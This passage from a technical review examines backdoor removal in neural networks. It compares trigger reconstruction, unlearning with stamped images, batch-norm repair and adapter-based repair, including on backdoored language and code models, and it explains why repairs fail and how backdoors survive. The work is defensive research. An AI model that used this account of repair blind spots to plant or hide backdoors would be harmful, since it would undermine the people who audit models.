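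The gap is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the label. The paper ran every rival method with its recommended settings, which for MESA means stamping about 1% of the images. BAERASER's loss counts stamped and clean images equally and adds the penalty on weight changes. The gap was also small on the simplest attack. With 3×3 BadNets triggers on CIFAR-10, attack success was 9.52% after fine-tuning with correct labels and 7.96% after BAERASER. Most of the difference came from the Trojan attack and IMC, where fine-tuning with correct labels left attack success at 58% to 75% on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues had removed most of a Trojan backdoor with clean images alone, so the fine-tuning in this comparison may have been too weak.

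The safeguard reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. The paper reports losing less than 5% accuracy, which is true on average across the four datasets, but the average loss on CIFAR-10 was 9.2 points. The clean set came from the test images, so some of the accuracy figures may include images the model had trained on.

Changing the ratio of β to α shows a trade-off between removing the backdoor and keeping clean accuracy. For the Trojan attack on CIFAR-10, a ratio of 0.001 cut attack success to 4.36% but lowered clean accuracy from 84.15% to 62.81%. A ratio of 100 kept clean accuracy at 75.63% but left attack success at 30.39%. A defender without the true trigger can measure clean accuracy directly, but not attack success.

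### Matching the unstamped answer

*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (TICU) takes the third option, in text classifiers. It inserts a trigger into each clean text and minimises the sum of four terms:

- the cross-entropy error on the clean text with its correct label;
- the difference between the output probabilities for the two versions of the text, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions;
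- 0.1 times the difference between their internal features, measured as one minus their cosine similarity;
- 0.05 times the squared distance between the new weights and the original ones.

A model that gives the target label to everything would satisfy the second term, since both versions of a text would get the same answer, but the first term rules this out. If the divergence is at most 0.02 in one direction, a trigger can change the probability of any label by at most √(0.02/2), or 10 percentage points. This bound holds only for the triggers and texts used in training, so it is not guaranteed for a trigger the defender missed.

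TICU doesn't need to know the target label, but it needs examples of the trigger. The paper assumes that the defender has the poisoned training data and finds suspicious texts in it by clustering their features. Words, phrases or sentence structures that are common in those texts and rare elsewhere become the triggers. The paper didn't test TICU with the true poisoned samples, so a poor result may come from the detection or the training.

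The paper inserts the trigger into every test text and compares the model's accuracy with that of a model retrained on clean data only, to catch triggers that now produce a different wrong answer. TICU came closer to the retrained model than the best rival did in 30 of 45 combinations of five language models, three datasets and three attacks. The rivals included plain gradient ascent, a more stable version of it, and NPO, which trains the model to treat the attacker's answer as a rejected one.

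The clearest case is Llama-2 on film reviews with a trigger that rewrites sentences into a rare grammatical structure. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Negative reviews turned positive | Accuracy on all triggered reviews |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 5.96 | 66.89 |
| TICU | 19.96 | 79.35 |
| Retrained on clean data | Not reported | 78.99 |

NPO has a much lower attack success rate than TICU. But if half the reviews are positive, NPO's two figures imply that it classified only about 40% of the triggered positive reviews correctly, so the trigger had begun to make it label positive reviews as negative. TICU was right on about 79% of the positive reviews and 80% of the negative ones, and the retrained model's score suggests that the rewriting itself accounts for most of the remaining errors. NPO's accuracy varied a lot between the three runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

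TICU also failed outright in some cases. With the same grammatical trigger on a Mistral model that sorts news by topic, 69.07% of the triggered texts from other classes still got the target label after TICU, and the best competing method did no better.

When the researchers removed the terms one at a time, dropping the penalty on weight changes did the most harm. On a Qwen model with a word trigger, it raised attack success from 9.33% to 40.93%. This is odd, because the penalty pulls the model back towards its backdoored weights. The paper attributes the result to the penalty stabilising training.

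Matching can also be combined with correct labels, as in BTI-DBF's repair.

### Wrong labels

The repair papers discussed so far don't vary the share of wrong labels, so what follows is mostly reasoning.

Random labeling mistakes should do little harm. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the label frequencies in its training data. If 10% of the stamped images have a wrong label, spread evenly over the nine other classes, then about 1.1% of the stamped images carry the target label. The model would learn to give that label a probability of about 1.1% when the trigger is present.

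If the backdoored model labels the images itself, the result depends on whether it does so before or after the defender stamps them. Labels assigned before stamping are about as accurate as the model is on clean data, which means roughly nine in ten are correct on CIFAR-10 but little more than half on Tiny ImageNet. Fine-tuning on them reinforces the model's mistakes. If the model labels the images after stamping, nearly all of them get the target label and the training strengthens the backdoor. Abdelraheem and colleagues deliberately strengthen the backdoor this way, but only to measure the change in the weights and subtract it.

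A wrong target label is a separate problem for methods that depend on the label. Abdelraheem and colleagues reconstructed a patch for a CLIP model with a SIG backdoor, and the model classified every image carrying it as "television". The original CLIP model did the same, so the patch was exploiting a bias that predated the backdoor. When they compared the two models' scores on the patched images, the scores for "banana", the true target, had shifted most. This comparison requires a clean copy of the model, which a defender will have only if the attacker started from a public one.

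### How many images to stamp

The stamped fraction of the fine-tuning images is about 1% in MESA, 20% in Neural Cleanse and 50% in BTI-DBF, which pairs every clean image with a stamped one.

For a training set of 50,000 images, the Neural Cleanse recipe takes a 10% sample, or 5,000 images, and adds the trigger to 20% of those, or 1,000. With ten classes of equal size, about 100 of the 1,000 already belong to the target class. Their correct label is the attacker's label, so training on them can't make the model ignore the trigger. The unlearning comes from the other 900, which make up 18% of the sample.

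Those 100 images matter more under gradient ascent, because it would train the model not to recognise real frogs in images that carry the trigger. The BAERASER paper leaves target-class images out of its poisoned data.

Neural Cleanse and MESA train on similar numbers of stamped images, although Neural Cleanse stamps 20% of its images and MESA about 1%. Neural Cleanse uses 1,000 stamped images in a single epoch. MESA stamps about 80 of its 8,000 images in each of ten epochs, or about 800 in total.

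In the earlier toy model, a smaller stamped fraction slows the repair. Clean images don't change the trigger weight v, so if only a share s of the images is stamped, each update to v is s times as large. The repair took 25 updates with every image stamped. It would take about 130 with 20% stamped and about 2,600 with 1%, with the same result. Real networks change many weights at once and evidently need far fewer updates, but a smaller stamped fraction should still mean longer training.

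Wang and colleagues published no table or chart to support their remark that the amount of data and the stamped fraction matter little, so a reader can't tell which values they tried.

*Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (2024) reports a real sweep on models that read program code. It repairs classifiers that, for example, judge whether a piece of code has a defect. The trigger is a function or variable name, such as "testo_init". The method searches for a name that activates the backdoor, then removes the parts that hardly affect the result, because unlearning those could teach the model to ignore harmless words.

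The researchers then varied the share of clean samples that carry the reconstructed name. For CodeBERT, one of the models, stamping 20% of the samples (about 218) was enough to remove the backdoor. Stamping too many lowered accuracy on ordinary code. Neural Cleanse also used 20%, which is encouraging, but the match may be a coincidence, since this repair changes only the last layer of a text model.

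The same setting can mean different things in different software. BackdoorBench's *defense.nc*, the implementation of Neural Cleanse that Wei and colleagues used, has one setting for the share of clean data and another for the share of stamped data. A user who entered the original paper's figures, 10% and 20%, might get twice as many stamped images as clean ones instead of a quarter as many.

### How much clean data, and which weights

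Most of the image-classifier experiments in earlier sections use a clean set of 5%. BAERASER's experiments varied the size from 1% to 10%. The repair worked better with more data, but even with 1%, about 500 images, it lowered attack success by up to 98 percentage points.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense*, used far less data. They fine-tuned on two correctly labeled stamped images per class, which is 86 images for a traffic-sign model with 43 classes. Three epochs of this fine-tuning reduced attack success to zero on that model and on two face-recognition models with patch triggers. Clean accuracy stayed the same or rose.

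However, their trigger was unusually good because it was a copy of the attacker's actual patch. The method examines the inputs that people send to the model, cuts out the smallest region that determines the answer, and pastes it on other images to see whether the model gives the same answer. The defender can therefore get the copy only after someone has used the patch. With the same small dataset and 20 epochs of training, Neural Cleanse also reduced the attack success rate to zero on traffic signs, but left it at 7.63% and 6.49% on the face models.

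Changing every weight is risky when the clean set is small, because the network can overfit and lose what it learned earlier. The repair for code models avoids this by tuning only the last layer. Zhou and colleagues tried tuning only the batch-normalisation layers.

A batch-normalisation layer subtracts a stored average from each feature, divides the result by a stored measure of spread, then applies a learned scale and offset. Zhou and colleagues argue that training on poisoned data adjusts these numbers so that a feature passes to the next layer only when the trigger is present.

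For example, suppose a feature averages 1 on clean images and 5 on stamped ones, and 10% of the training images were stamped. The stored average is 1.4. After the network subtracts this average, a clean image has −0.4, which the next step turns into zero, and a stamped image has 3.6, which passes through. If the defender runs only stamped images through the network, the stored average moves towards 5. A stamped image then ends up near zero, and a clean image stays negative.

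Zhou and colleagues tested two versions. BN-unlearning trains all the numbers in these layers on stamped images with correct labels. BN-cleaning updates only the stored averages and spreads, as in the example, so it needs no labels or gradients. They compared both with fine-tuning the whole traffic-sign network. Each cell shows attack success, then clean accuracy, in per cent.

| Attack | Before | Whole network | BN-unlearning | BN-cleaning |
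|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-Aware | 97.98 / 99.94 | 0 / 99.30 | 0 / 99.87 | 0 / 99.90 |
| Blended | 99.87 / 99.33 | 0 / 96.21 | 0 / 99.77 | 1.1 / 93.01 |
| WaNet | 99.67 / 99.67 | 0 / 99.32 | 0 / 99.87 | 2.5 / 99.79 |
| SIG | 99.83 / 99.94 | 0 / 99.56 | 0 / 99.97 | 0 / 99.97 |

BN-unlearning preserved accuracy best. On the patch attacks, it cut attack success to zero with a single image per class.

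These four attacks don't use patches, so the trigger-cutting method doesn't apply to them. The researchers appear to have stamped the images with the attacks' own triggers, which makes this a test of the fine-tuning with perfect knowledge of the triggers. They didn't report the effect of fine-tuning the same layers on clean images alone. Clean fine-tuning could account for part of the result, since it was enough to remove WaNet and Input-Aware backdoors from CIFAR-10 models in the *BAN* experiments. The argument that backdoors are hidden in these layers is even weaker. Changing a layer can disable a backdoor that the whole network carries, and networks without batch normalisation can have backdoors, as the researchers' own VGG16 model did.

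### When the repair destroys the model

Fine-tuning on stamped images usually lowers clean accuracy by a few points. In their appendix, Wei and colleagues recorded a case where Neural Cleanse cut it from 45.40% to 5.05%. The model was a VGG19 network trained on Tiny ImageNet, with a BadNets backdoor planted by poisoning 5% of the training data.

All the VGG19 models on Tiny ImageNet lost clean accuracy after the repair, and the losses follow no clear pattern. The table gives clean accuracy before and after, in per cent. The SSBA attack hides a different faint trigger in each image.

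| Attack | 5% of data poisoned | 10% of data poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 45.40 → 5.05 | 42.26 → 26.47 |
| Blended | 44.97 → 36.59 | 43.50 → 35.93 |
| Input-Aware | 48.55 → 14.76 | 46.36 → 38.51 |
| LF | 44.04 → 29.00 | 43.14 → 10.55 |
| SSBA | 44.00 → 4.03 | 41.67 → 28.23 |
| WaNet | 45.04 → 31.15 | 43.60 → 8.14 |

Wei and colleagues don't explain the collapse, but their other results rule out some causes. The dataset alone isn't responsible, because a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet never lost more than 5.2 points to the same repair. The network alone isn't responsible either, because VGG19 lost at most 4.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 on traffic signs. The small clean set can't fully explain the collapse, because fine-pruning also fine-tunes on clean images and left the worst-hit BadNets model with 43.76% accuracy, compared with 39.95% after SAU.

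The cause must therefore be specific to Neural Cleanse on this network and dataset. The training may have been unstable, since the VGG19 had no batch normalisation, which helps to keep training stable, and a learning rate that suits a ResNet could be too high for it. The irregular losses fit this explanation, because unstable training can do very different amounts of damage to similar models. The reconstructed triggers are another possible cause. With 200 classes and a model that is wrong more than half the time, the search may have returned large patches that hide much of the picture, or flagged several clean labels. Repeating the fine-tuning with the same settings on clean images only would distinguish the two explanations, but Wei and colleagues don't report such a test.

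The low attack success on these models is little evidence that the repair worked. The BadNets model assigned the target label to 0.42% of triggered images, but a model guessing at random among 200 classes would do so 0.5% of the time. This repair still scored 79.60 out of 100 on the defense effectiveness rating, because attack success had fallen much further than clean accuracy.

Unlike a surviving backdoor, this failure is easy to detect by testing the model on a few hundred held-out clean images after each epoch. A defender who saw accuracy fall from 45% to 5% could return to the original weights and try again with a lower learning rate or fewer stamped images.

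## How trigger quality affects removal

Most of the recipes in the previous section train on a reconstructed trigger. If the reconstruction is poor, a better choice of label or a larger clean set won't help much, because the training changes weights that the true trigger doesn't use. A reconstruction can also be good in one sense but useless in another.

### Four meanings of quality

Researchers judge reconstructed triggers in four ways, and a defender can check only one of them directly.

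| Meaning of quality | How researchers measure it | Can a defender measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness in pixels | Compare the pattern with the true trigger | No |
| Closeness in feature space | Compare the features of images carrying each trigger | No |
| Success in fooling the model | Count the stamped images that get the suspected label | Yes |
| Finding the target label | Compare the suspected label with the attacker's | No |

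A reconstructed trigger's success in fooling the model is weak evidence that unlearning it will remove the backdoor. In the earlier logistic example, a patch fooled the model as well as the true trigger did, but after training on that patch, the true trigger still had a 91% probability of success. Qiao and colleagues saw the same problem in real models, where fine-tuning on a single optimised patch left attack success rates ranging from 2.4% to 51.4%.

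A reconstructed trigger can differ from the true one and still reveal the target label. In the two Trojan models, Neural Cleanse found patches that were in the wrong part of the image and less than a fifth of the size of the true triggers, but it identified the right label both times.

Feature distance is an unreliable guide to whether the search found the right label. Xu, Huang and colleagues measured both on CIFAR-10, taking the distance between images with the reconstructed trigger and images with the real one. The mask-free search found the right label for BadNets in every run, although its images had the largest distance in the comparison, 71.12. On Input-Aware, Neural Cleanse's images had a small distance, but it usually found the wrong label. Removing the benign-feature mask from BTI-DBF brought its Blended images slightly closer to the real ones, from 1.79 to 1.53, but the share of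 runs that found the label fell from 100% to 42%.

Small distances can be misleading because some triggers barely move the features. Dividing each distance by how far the trigger moves the features would make the figures comparable across attacks, but the comparison lists only raw distances.

Within a single method, feature distance tracks removal to some extent. After one round of BTI-DBF's search and fine-tuning, attack success was lowest for Input-Aware, then WaNet, Blended and BppAttack, and the feature distances rise in the same order. BadNets is an exception, with the largest distance but middling attack success. The trend is also partly due to some attacks being easier to remove, since fine-tuning on clean images alone can remove Input-Aware and WaNet from CIFAR-10 models. Finding the right target label doesn't guarantee removal either. The search identified BppAttack's target in 98%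 of runs, but after one round the attack still worked almost half the time.

### When the scan flags nothing

Neural Cleanse must flag a target label before trigger quality can matter, because it returns the model unchanged if its outlier test flags none. This makes average results misleading. Across the seven attacks that Wei and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 models with a ResNet-18 design, the average attack success after Neural Cleanse was 29.96%. It cut five of the backdoors to an average of 2.31% but left the other two, Blended and SIG, working more than 98% of the time. On VGG19 the average was 55.42%. The three successful repairs averaged 4.26%, while the models with Input-Aware, SIG, SSBA and WaNet backdoors were left essentially unchanged.

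The same researchers found a different failure on Tiny ImageNet, where Neural Cleanse lowered the attack success rate only from 99.71% to 93.21% for Blended and from 98.57% to 85.56% for LF. Clean accuracy fell by about 3 points both times, so the fine-tuning must have run. Either the scan flagged the wrong label or the patch for the right label was a poor substitute for the trigger.

Neural Cleanse can be expected to miss backdoors that target every label, because its outlier test assumes that most labels are clean. Mu and colleagues trained five models, each with a different attack modified to send every class to the next one, and Neural Cleanse returned all five unchanged.

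When a scan misses a backdoor, the defense can do worse than fine-tuning without a scan. In Mu and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 tests, Neural Cleanse left the Input-Aware and WaNet backdoors untouched. Fine-tuning on the same clean images, without any trigger, largely removed both and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. A defender whose scan finds nothing could therefore still fine-tune the model, but this is not reliable, since fine-tuning left the BadNets backdoor on Tiny ImageNet almost intact.

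### Opposite results for Neural Cleanse

Mu et al. and Wei et al. both tested Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10. They used the same network design, poisoned 10% of the training data and gave the defender a 5% clean set. Their results agree only on BadNets. The table gives attack success in per cent.

| Attack | Mu and colleagues, before | After | Wei and colleagues, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
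| BadNets | 100.00 | 0.83 | 95.03 | 1.27 |
| Blended | 100.00 | 0.63 | 99.92 | 99.92 |
| SIG | 98.96 | 1.79 | 98.27 | 98.27 |
| Input-Aware | 99.24 | 99.24 | 98.26 | 0.76 |
| WaNet | 99.50 | 99.50 | 89.73 | 7.53 |

Mu and colleagues attribute their failures to the Input-Aware and WaNet triggers changing with the image. That is a good reason to expect failure, but it can't be a general rule. In Wei and colleagues' tests, the method removed those same two backdoors and missed two that use fixed patterns.

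Attacks with the same name can have different settings in different papers. Wei and colleagues took their attacks from BackdoorBench, a shared library of attacks and defences, and blended the Blended pattern into each image at 20% strength. They warn that an overlay this strong visibly changes the image and makes the attack hard for every defence. Mu and colleagues don't state their strength. The difference could matter because, on a CIFAR-10 image, a 20% overlay corresponds to a mask of size 205 and a 10% overlay to one of about 102, which is easier to detect as unusually small. Xu, Huang and colleagues used 10%, and Neural Cleanse found the Blended target in every one of their runs. Strength isn't the only factor, though, since Neural Cleanse cut the success rate of Wei and colleagues' 20% attack from 99.12% to 1.79% on VGG19.

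The two SIG models also differ. Wei and colleagues altered every image in the target class, and their model's clean accuracy was 84.48%. Mu and colleagues' model scored 94.81%, so they probably altered a smaller share of the class or trained the model differently. The outlier test needs a small patch that leads to the target label, and a network that has learned to recognise that class mainly by a wave across the whole image may have no such patch.

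For WaNet, Wei and colleagues' backdoor was weaker before removal, at 89.73% compared with 99.50%. The attack's extra training on randomly disturbed warps hides it from Neural Cleanse, so if that training worked less well in one set of models, the backdoor would have been easier to detect there. This is a guess, since neither group examines how well the training worked.

Small differences like these can change the outcome because the outlier test has a sharp threshold. In the invented ten-class model from earlier, the median mask size was 100 and the median absolute deviation was 10. If the target label's mask has a size of 70, its anomaly index is 2.02 and the model gets a full repair. If the mask has a size of 71, the index is 1.96 and the model gets no repair. Real WaNet models can score close to the threshold. The four that Tao and colleagues scanned with Neural Cleanse scored between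 1.03 and 1.74.

The successful WaNet repair may not depend on a good reconstruction. Fine-tuning starts whenever the scan flags a label, and fine-tuning on clean images removes most of a WaNet backdoor on CIFAR-10, so a false alarm on the wrong label could have produced the 7.53%. The published tables don't show whether this happened, because they give accuracy and attack success but not the mask sizes or flagged labels.

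### Repairing the wrong label

A scan can also flag a label that the attacker never used. In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) tested the effect of repairing such a label.

One method freezes the model and trains a low-rank adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. The adapter has 8,000 to 16,000 trainable parameters, while repairs that fine-tune a whole network change between 8 and 87 million.

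The method first uses the adapter to find the target label. For each class, it trains the adapter on images of that class and measures how far the weights move and in what direction. A backdoored model already has a strong route to its target label, so the target class should need only a small change, roughly in line with the existing weights. The method ranks the classes once with real images and once with images synthesised from the model. If the same class comes first in both rankings, the method repairs that class. Otherwise it keeps a short list of candidates.

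The two rankings agreed on 69.7% of 89 backdoored models, and the class they agreed on was the true target in 98.4% of those cases. When they disagreed, a list of about two classes included the target 63.0% of the time. Across all tests at a poisoning rate of 20%, the method's top choice was right for 86.7% of models, compared with 79.6% for K-arm and 35.1% for Neural Cleanse. The backdoor is harder to locate when the attacker poisons less data. On CIFAR-10, the classes chosen for repair included the target 96% of the time at a poisoning rate of 20% and 42% of the time at 1%.

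Arazzi and Nocera tested repairs on wrong labels using Narcissus, an attack that spreads a faint optimised pattern over the whole image and leaves the training labels correct. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the short list contained four classes, including the true target. When they repaired each class in turn, repairing the true target lowered attack success by 54 points, and repairing any of the other three did not lower it. Completing the repair on the true target then reduced attack success from 100% to 1.6% and clean accuracy from 76.3% to 71.9%.

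On a VGG19 model, the list of two classes did not include the true target, and the attack still succeeded 76.2% of the time after the repair. Jindal and colleagues' wrong-class control in CLIP models failed in a similar way.

The comparison of decoys is clear as an experiment but harder to use as a defence. Arazzi and Nocera propose running a repair for each candidate and keeping the one that makes the attack collapse. To check this, the defender needs a working trigger, but their threat model assumes the defender has no triggered images.

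Repairing every class does not safely avoid the problem. On the ResNet-18 Narcissus model, it removed the backdoor but lowered clean accuracy by 22.1 points, compared with 2.7 points when only the true target was repaired. On VGG19, it lowered clean accuracy by 13.4 points and attack success was still 100%. The small adapter may not have enough capacity to unlearn ten patterns at once. Wang and colleagues repaired all 43 labels of a traffic-sign model, but they fine-tuned the network itself.

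A false alarm on a clean model does much less harm. Arazzi and Nocera ran the whole procedure on 48 models without backdoors. It wrongly repaired a quarter of them, which lowered their clean accuracy by an average of 2.7 points.

### Compact and diffuse reconstructions

Once Arazzi and Nocera have a label, they search for a mask and pattern much as Neural Cleanse does, then choose a repair based on the size of the mask.

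The defense treats a compact mask, which appeared in about 71% of cases, as a sign that the search has located a real patch. It stamps the patch on clean images, keeps the correct labels, and trains the adapter on these images and on unstamped ones. It treats a large, diffuse mask as a failed search, because a warp or other change to the whole image doesn't fit the search's formula. Stamping a bad reconstruction would teach the model to ignore something irrelevant, so the defense briefly fine-tunes on clean images instead. The argument for this is that a trigger covering the whole image relies on many features that clean images also use, so ordinary training disturbs the backdoor.

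Clean fine-tuning removes some whole-image triggers, but in the *BAN* experiments on CIFAR-10, the Blended attack still worked on nearly every image afterward.

The removal results also don't show that attacks with compact triggers are easier to remove. Among models whose target the method had found, average attack success after repair was 26.8% on CIFAR-10 and 46.1% on CIFAR-100 for BadNets, compared with 13.6% and 7.3% for Blended, whose trigger covers the whole image. Results varied widely between models, with most near zero and a few hardly repaired. Over all datasets and attacks, the mean was 19.9% and the median 9.7%.

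### When the defender knows the true trigger

A defender who knew the true trigger could remove the backdoor completely if poor reconstructions were the only obstacle. Abad and colleagues tested removal with the true trigger on three datasets and two network designs. They fine-tuned each backdoored model for five epochs on data in which 10% of the images carried the true trigger but kept their correct labels.

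For BadNets, Blended and WaNet, this reduced the true trigger's success to nearly random guessing and mostly preserved clean accuracy, but part of the Input-Aware backdoor survived. The researchers suggest it survived because each image has its own trigger.

"Random guessing" here means about 10% on CIFAR-10, and the same triggers also worked about 10% of the time on models that had never had a backdoor. Abad and colleagues probably counted images that already belong to the target class, which make up a tenth of the test set. Most other papers exclude those images, and by that count these attacks had almost stopped working.

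They then searched for other patterns, computed separately for each image, that make the model predict the target label by moving the image's features in the same direction as the true trigger. Patterns computed before the repair often still worked after it, and new patterns computed on the repaired model also worked well.

They give exact figures for two other repairs, BAN and NAD, on CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 models. These are success rates in per cent.

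| Attack | True trigger after BAN | New patterns after BAN | True trigger after NAD | New patterns after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73 | 80.88 | 8.92 | 63.38 |
| Blended | 9.44 | 87.48 | 7.86 | 79.11 |
| WaNet | 8.58 | 81.96 | 10.37 | 68.06 |
| Input-Aware | 21.13 | 74.22 | 10.43 | 85.02 |

Abad and colleagues state in their introduction that such patterns succeed more than 90% of the time on repaired models. The rate was between 63% and 87% for models repaired with BAN or NAD, still far above the true trigger's.

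### Unlearning the substitute patterns

Abad and colleagues also fine-tuned a backdoored model on the substitute patterns with correct labels. They report that attack success stayed above 95% on CIFAR-10 for BadNets, Blended and WaNet, and they describe this as a failure to remove the original trigger. But the caption to their results defines attack success as the success of the substitute pattern used in fine-tuning, so the figure doesn't measure whether the original trigger still worked.

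Each cell gives the success rate in per cent on ResNet-18, then on VGG19, for patterns that change each colour value by at most 8 of 255 levels.

| Dataset | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Input-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.70 / 97.42 | 95.73 / 98.03 | 99.28 / 97.67 | 17.76 / 75.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.35 / 59.99 | 74.01 / 74.32 | 83.47 / 76.59 | 15.89 / 27.41 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 36.54 / 39.74 | 89.84 / 96.08 | 53.18 / 32.10 | 10.88 / 11.38 |

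Success was above 95% in only seven of the 24 cases, six of them on CIFAR-10. When the researchers searched again on the fine-tuned models and allowed changes of up to 32 levels, the new patterns succeeded more than 90% of the time for BadNets, Blended and WaNet on every dataset and network.

The fine-tuning seems to have had almost no effect on the patterns. Ordinary targeted attacks on the ResNet-18 models, with the same limit of 8 levels, succeeded at nearly the same rates before any repair. For BadNets, Blended and WaNet, the success rates before and after differ by less than 3 points on all three datasets.

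The substitute triggers in Abad and colleagues' models probably kept working because each was computed for one image, and training a model to resist the patterns for some images doesn't necessarily protect it against the patterns for others. The fine-tuning may also have been too mild. Mu and colleagues fine-tuned on an adversarial example of every clean image, which cut the true triggers' success rate to 1.39% or less on CIFAR-10. So the true triggers in Abad and colleagues' models may have stopped working even though the substitutes did not.

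### Whether a surviving pattern is a surviving backdoor

Adversarial examples also fool classifiers that never had a backdoor, so a pattern that makes a repaired model predict the target label might work just as well on a clean model.

Abad and colleagues show that their patterns move features in the same direction as the true trigger, and they offer this as evidence that the patterns reach the backdoor. However, their search rewards movement in that direction, so the result is expected. They also found that ordinary targeted attacks produce similar movement, and they take this as a sign that those attacks reach the backdoor too. But the direction leads towards features that the last layer classifies as the target label, so any attack aimed at that label could move the features partly that way, whether or not it uses the backdoor.

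The figures offer some support for the idea that the planted backdoor matters. The four Tiny ImageNet ResNet-18 models have the same design, target label and limit on pixel changes, and differ mainly in the attacker's method. The patterns' success ranged from 10.88% on the Input-Aware model to 89.84% on the Blended one, whereas we would expect similar success on all four if the patterns exploited only ordinary weaknesses. However, there is no figure for a clean model. If that figure were 35%, the Blended model would still be unusually easy to push to the target label after fine-tuning, but the BadNets model would look normal.

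The deciding control is to train a clean model of the same design on the same data, fine-tune it the same way, and run the same search towards the same label with the same limits. If the patterns found on the clean model succeed about as often as those found on the repaired model, the latter are no evidence of a remaining backdoor. Abad and colleagues tested clean models only with the original triggers, so they did not run this control. Mu and colleagues ran adversarial attacks on clean and backdoored models, but not on repaired ones.

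An easier check needs only the repaired model. The defender can run the search towards each label and see whether the attacker's label is easier to reach than the others. A single small pattern that sends most images to the attacker's label would be stronger evidence that the backdoor remains, because such patterns are much harder to find in clean models. Abad and colleagues leave the search for such a pattern to future work.

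Zhu and colleagues included clean models in their test for backdoor remnants. Brief fine-tuning on partly poisoned data revived backdoors in repaired models but did not create one in clean models, so part of the original backdoor must have survived the repair. Far more of it came back after Shared Adversarial Unlearning, which trains on adversarial examples, than after unlearning the true trigger. By this measure, unlearning the exact trigger removes most of the backdoor, while training on a substitute can leave much of it in place even when the attack appears to have stopped working.
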